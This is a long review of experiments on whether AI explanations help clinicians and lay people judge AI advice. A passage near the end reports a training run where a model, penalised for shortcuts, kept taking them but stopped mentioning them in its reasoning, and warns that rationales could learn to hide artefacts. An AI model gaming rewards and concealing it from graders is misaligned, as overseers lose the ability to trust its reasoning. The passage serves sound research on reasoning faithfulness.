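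Designers who accept this theory should try to shorten the check rather than add detail. For a plant alarm, for instance, the display could name one gauge and the reading the operator should find there if the alarm is real.

### Making people think before they accept

Designers can also change when people see the AI's advice. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues studied what they call cognitive forcing, for example requiring people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. According to Mishra and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance but takes more effort, which is a serious drawback for a team with thousands of alerts a day.

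Committing to an answer first has other limits. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may cling to their first answer and reject good advice. Committing first also doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice. Matschak and colleagues counted changes from participants' initial answers and found that participants still gave up right answers for wrong ones.

*Beyond Recommender* (2024) found a similar trade-off when it varied the AI's role. An AI that acted as devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, while one that simply made recommendations did the reverse. A devil's advocate makes both g and h negative in the accounting formula, which means people lose accuracy when the AI is right and gain it when the AI is wrong. This raises average accuracy only if the AI is wrong often enough. A third role, in which the AI offered analysis and left the conclusion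 to the person, reduced both kinds of mistake when the AI performed poorly.

A simpler remedy is to show people how likely the AI is to be right. Mishra and colleagues cite several experiments in which this helped people tell good advice from bad. But when Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments, they found no significant effect of showing the AI's confidence.

Explanations may work better if people see them before starting work. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German estate agents estimated the asking prices of flats and could hand any flat over to an AI, but they had to decide without seeing the AI's estimate. Half of them first studied charts of how the AI generally used features such as floor area and year of construction, but received no explanations for the individual flats they had to price.

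Agents who hadn't seen the charts expected 54% of their estimates to fall within 10% of the asking price, but only 11% did. The charts barely improved the agents' own estimates, but they reduced average overconfidence from 43 to 29 percentage points. Agents who had seen the charts handed over 54% of the flats instead of 41%, and the average error of the combined estimates fell from about €335,000 to €184,000.

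In a second experiment, 200 finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. The gain in accuracy was smaller, from 63.2% to 66.0%. The effect on confidence appeared mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from the person's own, and this difference seems to have made people doubt themselves.

The AI alone would still have been more accurate than the estate agents, with an average error of about €114,000. But people who had seen the charts became better at deciding which cases to keep, something that explanations of individual outputs have rarely achieved. An operator could study charts like these during training, when no alarm is waiting.

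## Do explanations of diagnostic models help clinicians?

Many participants in the pooled experiments had no training for their task, such as guessing incomes or spotting fake hotel reviews. Clinicians may get more from an explanation because they know what disease looks like. Researchers have tested explanations such as heat maps, similar cases and named findings on clinicians, mostly with medical images.

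### Many small studies

The 2026 imaging review by Ud Din and colleagues covers 51 studies. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers judged only eight studies to be at low risk of bias. They sorted the results by outcome, counting only studies that measured the outcome directly:

| Outcome | Studies | Benefit | Mixed | No effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
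| Clinicians trusted the AI more | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clinicians found the explanation useful | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Decisions improved | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety improved or over-reliance fell | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, a benefit means only that trust rose, whether or not that trust was warranted. The last row is the most worrying, although six studies are too few for firm conclusions. In Bergomi and colleagues (2025), one of the two studies that found harm, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included cases it got wrong.

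The 23 favourable results for decisions are weaker evidence for explanations than they appear, because the reviewers accepted either "no explanation" or "no AI" as the baseline. In one study they cite as showing a benefit, neurosurgeons' accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's answer alone and 88.5% with the AI's answer and an explanation.

Most studies in this field also report favourable results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, and 121 reported good results on whatever outcome the researchers had chosen. Of the 53 studies that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported improvements. But 22, including some of those 38, found that the format mattered, and that some formats added mental effort or encouraged over-reliance.

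### What heat maps add to the AI's answer

*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) measured the AI's contribution separately from that of its heat map. In the study, 35 neurosurgeons and trainees in Canada read MRI scans of 25 brain tumours and decided whether each was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade tumour. The AI classified 22 of the 25 tumours correctly.

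For each scan, the doctor gave her own answer, saw the AI's answer and could change hers, then saw a heat map and could change it again. The researchers had compared 16 explanation methods and chosen SmoothGrad because it did best in their tests of faithfulness. These are the numbers of right answers at each step:

| | Doctor alone | After the AI's answer | After the heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (670 decisions) | 576 | 612 | 616 |
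| AI wrong (89 decisions) | 50 | 42 | 43 |

After seeing the AI's answer, doctors changed 44 decisions, always to agree with it. This corrected 36 mistakes and introduced 8. The heat maps led to only 13 further changes, 9 of them right and 4 wrong. A difference that small could easily be chance. When the AI was wrong, 47 of the doctors' answers were wrong before they saw the heat maps and 46 afterwards.

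The order of the steps may have put the heat maps at a disadvantage because, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, doctors who had already answered twice may have been reluctant to change their minds again. But the doctors' comments suggest another reason. The maps showed where the important areas were but not what the AI had found there. One doctor wondered whether a highlighted area was dead tissue in the middle of the tumour, but a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere was not highlighted.

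The doctors also rated how well each heat map matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10. A map for one of the AI's wrong answers averaged 6.65, while a map for one of its right answers averaged 3.13. A doctor who used the maps to decide whether to accept the AI's answer would probably have made a mistake on both scans. Before each map appeared, the researchers asked whether the doctor wanted to see it, and 23 of the 35 doctors said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans. Doctors were more likely to want the map when they disagreed with the AI.

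Only three of the 25 scans came with wrong advice, which is weak evidence about whether heat maps help people catch errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a much larger scale. The researchers gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. The clinicians estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

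On two cases without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Another six cases came with predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. These are the changes from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| | AI-only condition | AI with heat maps |
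|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model did much more harm than the ordinary model did good. Heat maps reduced that harm by an estimated 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made no difference or made it worse. Even a reduction of 7.2 points would leave about a third of the harm.

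By these figures, the AI without heat maps helps on average as long as fewer than about 20% of patients get biased predictions (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20). With heat maps, the limit rises to about 33%. A hospital shouldn't rely on the higher limit, because the small gains from heat maps could be due to chance and it usually doesn't know how many of its predictions are biased.

Ud Din and colleagues also discuss two experiments whose results are consistent with their own. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions about mammograms from 92 radiologists. Heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a poor explanation algorithm can't account for the failure. Nagendran and colleagues (2024) tracked physicians' eye movements and found that physicians paid no more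 attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

More detail can even make explanations less useful. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer model, beginning with its confidence and then adding maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest display, and said the detailed ones were harder to understand.

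### A gain that may come from looking twice

A study of skin cancer diagnosis had a better result. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, showed 76 dermatologists 16 close-up photographs each, half of melanomas and half of harmless moles. They had trained their AI on dermatologists' annotations to name the features dermatologists look for and mark where they appear. These explanations are much closer to a doctor's reasoning than a heat map is. However, the network outputs the diagnosis and the features separately, so the features it names may not be the ones that determined its diagnosis.

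The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentages of melanomas and moles they identified correctly, was 79.9% with only the AI's diagnosis. It rose to 82.7% with explanations, a statistically significant improvement. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well. The average gain of 2.8 percentage points means that each dermatologist classified less than half a photograph more correctly, on average, out of 16.

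The order of the phases could explain some or all of that gain. Every dermatologist first judged the photographs with the AI's diagnosis alone, then judged them again with explanations. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may have influenced the second, but they cite research showing that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. That research used radiological images. Even dermatologists who remembered none of the photographs may have improved because they had got used to the task and the AI. They may also have been tired or bored by the second round, which would hide part of the explanations' benefit.

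The eye-tracking data don't settle the question. When dermatologists agreed with the AI, their eyes paused on the display 14.2 times per photograph in the first round and 16.7 times in the second. When they disagreed, the figures were 19.6 and 22.7. The explanations in the second round gave them more to look at, so some extra pauses are unsurprising, but looking longer could have led them to correct a few answers regardless of what the explanations contained.

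*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* avoids this problem in its test of clinicians on photographs of people with genetic syndromes. Two groups judged each photograph unaided and then looked at it again with the AI's prediction, but only one group also saw explanations. Since both groups got a second look, the second look can't explain a difference between them.

Other findings also make the dermatology result promising rather than established. Twenty-five of the participants used a dedicated eye tracker instead of a webcam, and their gain, from 84.0% to 86.3%, was not statistically significant. An earlier study by Chanda and colleagues also found only a small, non-significant gain over plain AI. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the earlier system confused people by listing every feature it had detected, including doubtful ones, while the new one showed only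 the feature detected with the highest confidence. This explanation is plausible and would be easy to test by randomly assigning dermatologists to the two versions.

### Marked areas, similar cases and named findings

Comparing different explanations of the same advice can show whether the format matters. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared two formats for chest X-rays. One pointed to the suspicious area, and the other showed similar images from earlier patients. According to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*, 132 of the 220 participants were radiologists, and the rest were physicians from other fields. Each participant read eight X-rays with advice from a simulated AI designed to perform about as well as an expert, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*.

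The explanation's format affected both the physicians' accuracy and their trust, even when they were unaware of it. In Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, Paul Yi, one of the researchers, says that physicians tended to trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly when it pointed to an area, whether or not the diagnosis was right. This saves time when the diagnosis is right but is dangerous when it is wrong. If physicians don't notice the effect, a hospital can't discover it by asking them which display they prefer.

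Similar cases and counterfactuals look more promising than heat maps. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that one reason is that comparing cases makes clinicians think actively instead of just looking at an image. The idea resembles cognitive forcing, which makes people reason before they accept an answer. Evidence for the idea among clinicians is still limited.

In the largest experiment behind this conclusion, Mertes and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactual images, LIME heat maps or another kind of heat map. Counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants had no medical expertise, and trust and satisfaction don't show whether anyone made better decisions.

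The two studies that found safety benefits were much smaller, both by Federico Cabitza and colleagues. In one, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of highlighted parts of the image, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians were more accurate when they saw evidence for and against a diagnosis than when they saw a single prediction, and their trust better matched the AI's reliability. These designs deserve larger trials, ideally by other teams, because ten or sixteen people are too few to show whether the benefit would hold in an ordinary hospital.

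Studies of prostate MRI allow a rough comparison between heat maps and explanations that name medical findings. Gulum and colleagues found in 2022 that heat maps didn't help ten readers detect lesions. In 2024 they reported that ten radiologists considered such maps hard to understand and clinically useless, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. Hamm and colleagues (2023) gave seven readers an interactive system that explained its output through medical concepts, and reported better scoring of suspicious lesions. But the studies used different AI systems and different readers, so the form of the explanation may not account for the different results.

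### Why the results differ

Some experiments include only cases in which the AI's advice is correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations made clinicians more accurate in one such experiment. In the accounting formula, the experiment measures *g*, the gain when the AI is right, but not *h*, the loss when it is wrong.

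Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, by contrast, tested an AI that had done well in the laboratory but was right about only 12 of the 21 sets of bone X-rays in the study. Nine sets showed an injury or disease, so a program that called every patient healthy would have done equally well. The participants, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, judged the X-rays before and after seeing a heat map, and again after seeing the AI's diagnosis. The AI's feedback generally made them more accurate, but not when the AI was wrong, and it didn't help students judge abnormal X-rays. The participants' trust in the AI fell during the study, which was sensible given its performance.

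An AI's average effect therefore depends on how many of its errors the researchers include. Jabbour and colleagues' ordinary and biased models led to opposite conclusions about whether AI helped the same clinicians.

The clinicians' expertise matters too. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that correct AI advice with explanations helped doctors who don't specialise in reading X-rays. People with less experience of a task make more mistakes that good advice can correct, but they are also less able to recognise bad advice. However, Chanda and colleagues found no link between dermatologists' years of experience and how much they gained from explanations.

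Experts may also make little use of the AI's advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 sets of skin images before and after seeing the AI's advice. The dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in 487 of the 569 cases where they were right and it was wrong. They corrected 139 mistakes and introduced 82, a net gain of 57 correct answers in about 5,350 decisions, or about 1 percentage point.

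More experienced dermatologists relied on the advice less. The study didn't test explanations, but these experts' main problem was under-reliance, so an explanation that convinced them more often when the AI was right could help a great deal. The same explanation could do harm with students, who may accept bad advice more readily.

The task probably also matters, because it determines whether a clinician can use a heat map to check the AI's answer. If the AI reports a small fracture and marks the spot, a doctor can look there and see whether the bone is broken. The neurosurgeons could usually see the tumour without help. They had to decide how aggressive it was, and a patch of colour on the tumour doesn't show that. This agrees with the theory that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check, but the experiments differ in so many other respects that they don't test the theory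 directly.

An accurate explanation can also help or harm, depending on whether the AI is right. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared visual and written explanations of medical images and assessed the accuracy of each. When the AI was right, explanations with many errors made people perform worse. When the AI was wrong, accurate explanations misled people into agreeing with it. Suppose an AI correctly points out a shadow in the left lung but wrongly diagnoses pneumonia. A doctor who checks the explanation will find the shadow and may then accept the diagnosis, although a tumour could cast the same shadow.

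Researchers can test whether clinicians respond to an explanation's content by giving them false explanations without telling them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which clinicians first chose an insulin dose, then saw the AI's recommended dose, and finally saw an explanation with randomly shuffled reasons. If clinicians grow just as confident after a false explanation as after a genuine one, the content isn't convincing them. Few studies of explanations include this kind of test, which works much like a placebo in a drug trial.

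### Explanations in working hospitals

In laboratory studies, clinicians are given an image and asked for an answer, but in a hospital they may also examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. They are also busier there, and a much smaller share of their cases are serious. For example, half of the photographs shown to the dermatologists were of melanomas, while most moles they examine in a clinic are harmless.

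Ud Din and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2025 and found only four that tested explanations in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, Carlile and colleagues (2020) added an AI with Grad-CAM heat maps to an emergency department's software during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ud Din and colleagues report that the 45 participating physicians didn't change their diagnoses of chest X-rays, although the model was accurate. The study tested the AI and heat maps together, so it doesn't show whether heat maps are better than no explanation. The physicians may have already known the diagnosis or had no time to consider the AI's.

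By contrast, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors at three centres graded the narrowing of neck arteries more accurately with an AI that explained its assessment of ultrasound videos in real time. Reading such a video is a narrower task than diagnosing an emergency patient, and the doctors could use the output as they read the video. But the review doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the AI itself.

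Bashir and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of ultrasound scans of unborn babies with 46 clinicians at six hospitals. The system pointed out anatomical landmarks and problems with image quality, and clinicians judged these explanations useful in about three quarters of cases. Pointing out a poor scan could help even if it never changes a diagnosis, because the clinician can repeat the scan while the patient is still there. The ratings don't show how often clinicians repeated scans or whether their measurements improved.

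None of the 51 studies measured whether explanations improved patients' outcomes. Such research is possible, since Strong and colleagues found studies of other clinical AI that recorded asthma attacks, surgical complications and deaths. None of the 51 studies followed clinicians over time either, so we still don't know whether clinicians gradually learn when to distrust the AI or stop looking at the explanations.

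## Do written explanations from language models help?

The neurosurgeons who tested heat maps could see where the AI had marked a tumour but not what it had found there. A written rationale can describe the finding, such as an uneven border on a mole or masses in the liver that suggest a spreading cancer, and a clinician can read it without special training.

Developers produce these rationales with language models, which are neural networks trained to generate text. In some products, a separate model makes the diagnosis and a language model then justifies it. In others, the language model does both. The results can look identical on a screen, but neither arrangement guarantees that the text describes how the diagnosis was made.

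### Where the words come from

A language model that justifies another model's diagnosis typically receives the image and the diagnosis, but not the calculation behind it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this arrangement in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. An image classifier judged whether a mole was a melanoma, and GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that can process images, wrote the explanations. If the classifier had responded to a ruler a doctor had laid beside the mole, nothing in GPT-4V's input would have shown this. GPT-4V would probably have described the mole's shape and colour, because medical texts associate those with melanoma.

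In one case studied by Xu and colleagues, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma. One sign listed in the rationale was that the two halves of the mole didn't match. Harmless moles of this kind are often irregular, so a reader could confirm the mismatch in the photograph and become more convinced of the wrong diagnosis. The researchers found that the rationales rarely included invented signs of disease, but often included signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

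A developer can test such a rationale by giving the language model the same photograph with the opposite diagnosis. If the model writes an equally convincing case for "harmless", the rationale gives the reader no reason to prefer either diagnosis.

Language models write a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on what they have already written. When a model explains its own answer, the reasons can therefore influence the answer only if they come first. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked GPT-4 to diagnose patients and explain its reasoning step by step. In their published example, a woman has a mass in one eye and many more in her liver. GPT-4's first sentence correctly names a melanoma that has spread from the eye, and the reasoning steps come after it. One step is headed "Pathological Confirmation",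 although the case description mentions only that surgeons removed the eye partly to obtain tissue, not what the tissue showed.

Even the reasons a model writes before its answer may not be the real ones. Most of a network's calculation is never put into words, so a model could use a hint from the referral letter and then write only about the scan. Anthropic, a company that develops language models, treats their written reasoning cautiously because it may not be faithful. Spitzer and colleagues also acknowledge that such explanations can be unfaithful, in which case they are of little help in checking a model's reasoning.

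Developers can make this worse by accident. During training, models sometimes earn a good grade by taking shortcuts instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms connected with shortcuts had become 61% less frequent in the reasoning by the end of the run, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions had become 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

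The run didn't contribute to any released model, and its percentages don't apply to medical products. But a similar pressure could easily arise in those products if a supplier trains a language model on clinicians' ratings of its rationales. A rationale that mentions relying on a ruler would get a poor rating, so the model may learn to leave the ruler out of its rationales.

An unfaithful rationale can still be useful. If it mentions a fleck of calcium at a particular spot and the radiologist finds one there, the fleck is evidence about the patient even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer. As with heat maps, only an experiment can show whether people make better decisions with the text than without it.

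### Lay people judging moles

*Nature Medicine* published the experiment by Xu and colleagues in August 2026. It had two main parts, one with 623 members of the public and one with 153 primary care physicians. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays, all of which gave the AI's prediction and confidence level. The AI-only display added nothing else, and the other three added a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images or a written rationale. The researchers also varied whether people saw the AI's advice before or after making their own first decision.

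The lay people each judged 12 photographs, deciding whether a mole was a melanoma. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about exactly ten of them. Without the AI, people judged 69.7% correctly, and with it 75.8%. They would have done better still by copying the AI every time, which would have given them 83.3%. These are the changes in accuracy for each display, in percentage points:

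| Display | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written rationale | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays rank in the same order in every column, so those that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. We would expect this if the displays differed only in how strongly they persuaded people. The similar images may have had this effect because the program retrieved only images with the diagnosis the AI had predicted. When the AI called a harmless mole a melanoma, the person saw only melanomas, not the harmless moles that might have made her doubt the AI.

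The quality of the text made little difference. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right and the explanations had low ratings, written rationales still raised accuracy by 11.7 points more than heat maps and 9.2 points more than similar images. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found rationales more convincing when they were vague or generic. When the AI was wrong, rationales also made people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

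Xu and colleagues think a fluent written explanation is easier to accept than a heat map, which the viewer has to interpret. They also acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. A more tentative rationale might have done less harm, but it might also have helped less.

### How often the AI has to be right

Compared with the prediction alone, the rationale added 4.8 points when the AI was right (13.4 − 8.6) and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). By the accounting formula for pooled experiments, the two effects cancel out when the AI is right with probability *q*, where

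4.8 *q* = 6.5 (1 − *q*)

so *q* = 6.5 / 11.3, or about 58%. In the experiment, the AI was right 83.3% of the time, and the rationale's average benefit was 2.9 points.

The break-even point is uncertain. The overall differences between the four displays were not statistically significant. The extra harm from rationales when the AI was wrong was significant, but an analysis that adjusted for people's backgrounds put it anywhere from 0.3 to 9.3 points. Replacing the 6.5 points in the calculation with the ends of that range gives a break-even point anywhere from 6% to 66%. The calculation also assumes that the effects stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes, although people who often catch the AI making mistakes would presumably start to ignore it.

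According to the same figures, the AI's prediction alone makes lay people more accurate than having no AI only if it is right more than 63% of the time. With a rationale, the threshold is 61%. By these estimates, any AI that is accurate enough to help lay people is also accurate enough for a rationale to raise their average accuracy further, although they catch fewer of the AI's mistakes when they see one.

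For operators, the relevant accuracy is the share of alarms that are real. This was about half for the bleed detectors and 9% for the security analysts in the earlier example. If the analysts reacted to rationales as the lay people did, which is a big assumption, adding a rationale to every alarm would lower their own accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points, because each false alarm would come with a fluent argument for taking it seriously.

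### Physicians gained more from the prediction alone

The physicians had a harder task. They saw photographs of skin conditions and typed in up to three diagnoses, with no list to choose from. The researchers expected the AI to be right in about 79% of cases. Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time.

Physicians' accuracy improved by 25.8 points when they saw the prediction alone and by 17.7 points when they also saw a written rationale. The difference of 8.1 points wasn't statistically significant, and its interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 in favour of the rationale. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that adding rationales made physicians more accurate, but it can't establish that they did harm.

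When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed with any of the displays. Xu and colleagues call this resilience, and Zewe describes the physicians as more likely to recognise the AI's mistakes. That may be so, but people who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose, and wrong advice often just replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. Their caution must also have led them to reject a lot of right advice, or to list it second or third. Averaged over the displays, their first diagnosis was right about a third of the time with the AI's help, and their three diagnoses together included the right one about 60% of the time.

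The researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty, and the students deferred to the AI more than the physicians had. But the measure of deference was crude, because it counted people as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time without advice would miss both of two such cases 78% of the time, so the measure partly reflects lack of knowledge rather than deference. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had performed worse before they saw the AI's advice.

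Rationales did clearly help physicians judge how likely they were to be right. Among those who read them, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. The benefit held even when the AI was wrong, whereas the other displays made confidence a worse guide to accuracy in those cases. Doctors who can tell when they are likely to be wrong know when to refer a patient to a dermatologist, which could matter more in a clinic than a few points of accuracy. However, physicians in the experiment could not refer patients.

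### Showing the advice first

People who started with the AI's advice no longer saw it when they made their final decision, so both groups had received the same information by then. The groups' final accuracy differed by half a percentage point among lay people and 2 points among physicians, and neither difference was significant.

Seeing the advice first seemed to make people more deferential. Among lay people, the share who deferred completely was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, though the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for background. The largest rise among physicians, 19 points, was in the group given written rationales. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, treats this as a vulnerability among physicians. But the study divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, or about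 19 in each, so the rise amounts to roughly four people.

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions helped doctors most when they came before the doctors had formed a first hypothesis. Both can be right, because early advice has more influence, which is good if the advice is correct. A clinic whose doctors mostly ignore good advice might reasonably show them the AI's diagnosis first, while a clinic whose trainees accept everything might have them commit to their own first.

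### Radiologists with step-by-step reasons

Spitzer and colleagues published a much more favourable result in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2026. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, which gave 2,020 assessments. One randomly chosen group worked without AI, and three others saw GPT-4's advice in different formats:

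| | Standard answer | List of five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| GPT-4's accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| How often they followed wrong diagnoses | 25 to 31% | 63 to 80% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasons beat the standard answer by 7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Standard answers were meant to have no explanation, but some gave brief reasons or paraphrased the case, so the comparison is between a lot of reasoning and little or none.

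GPT-4's advice was also more accurate when it was asked to reason step by step. It got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. A radiologist who copied every answer without reading the reasons would have scored 5 points higher, so the extra correct answer could account for much of the 7.2-point difference.

The researchers tried several ways of removing this and other differences:

- Adjusting for the radiologists' experience and skills left the gap at 7.0 points, but the interval now included zero (−0.9 to 14.9).
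- Adjusting for decision time and for the length of the advice and the answers reduced it to 2.5 points. This may correct too much, because reasons could help precisely by making people spend longer on a case.
- Adjusting for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right still favoured step-by-step reasons. The odds of a right answer were about 1.7 times as high, with an interval from 1.1 to 2.5.
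- Among cases where GPT-4 did equally well in all three formats, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasons and 89.6% with the standard answer, which was not a significant difference. The list of five, the worst format overall, reached 95.8%.

Step-by-step reasons probably helped these radiologists, but by less than 7.2 points. The language model produced better answers when asked to reason, so a hospital might want to ask for reasoning even if nobody reads it.

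Spitzer and colleagues believe the reasons worked by helping radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasons are compared with the list of five. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasons (30%) as with the standard answer (25 to 31%). The step-by-step reasons had an advantage over the standard answer when the diagnosis was right, mainly when the explanation contained errors. In those cases, 94.0% followed the step-by-step advice and 81.2% the standard answer. With step-by-step advice, radiologists followed right diagnoses slightly less often when the explanation was correct (90.8%), the reverse of what one would expect if they had been checking the steps.

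Doctors are taught to think in lists of possible diagnoses, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete, so readers stop looking for a sixth. Radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful, so asking them wouldn't have revealed which one worked.

In an experiment for *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 22 clinicians an AI's reasons for diagnosing lung disease as a decision tree, flowchart, table or highlighted text. The clinicians trusted highlighted text most and took longest with flowcharts, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. They were right more than 95% of the time even with a less reliable AI, so no format could have improved their accuracy much.

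### How both experiments can be right

The results for clinicians may be compatible, although they point in opposite directions. Physicians did 8.1 points worse with rationales than with the prediction alone, and radiologists did 7.2 points better with long reasons than with short ones. The interval for the physicians extends to a benefit of 4.4 points, and the interval for the radiologists starts at a benefit of 0.3, so a small benefit in both groups would fit the data. The true effect could still differ between two such different tasks.

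One difference is that the radiologists could check more of what the explanations said. They were working in their own field, and each case came with a description of the patient. If GPT-4 mentioned masses in the liver, they could look for them in the description or on the scan. The primary care physicians had a single photograph, no history and little skill at the task. Lay people had even less basis for checking the explanation. Xu says in the Columbia article that for them, the explanation may itself become part of the evidence.

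The two models also produced their rationales under different conditions. GPT-4V had to justify the classifier's decision, even if the photograph suggested a different one. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 made its own diagnoses, and asking it for reasons improved them. Readers can benefit from better answers even if the reasons don't help them judge those answers.

Longer explanations made both the lay people and the radiologists more likely to accept correct advice, but neither group became better at rejecting wrong advice than people who saw only a prediction or a short answer.

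In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern outside medicine. In their experiment, 228 people screened 48 entries to a health innovation competition. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, 72 were experts and 156 were volunteers from the wider community. They worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. Over 3,002 decisions, both AI groups screened better than people working alone. Adding a rationale made screeners follow the recommendation more often but did not improve their decisions. There was also some evidence that rationales led people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

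### What stronger models change

Both medical experiments used models from the GPT-4 generation, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. If a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, the average effect of a rationale improves. If lay people still reacted as they did in the mole experiment, adding rationales to an AI that is right 83.3% of the time would produce 40 more right answers and 11 more wrong ones per thousand photographs. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the figures would be 46 and 3.

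Stronger models can also write better rationales, citing the particular earlier scan or blood test that supports a diagnosis. A clinician can check that evidence in a few seconds, which could help her reject wrong advice. The rationales in these experiments didn't help with that, and whether better ones would needs testing with clinicians.

However, the remaining mistakes may be harder to catch. They will be rarer, so people will have less practice at noticing them, and the written explanations for them may be more persuasive. Greater capability also does not make written reasoning faithful. Google's training run shows that the way developers train a model can make its reasoning less informative while the shortcuts continue.

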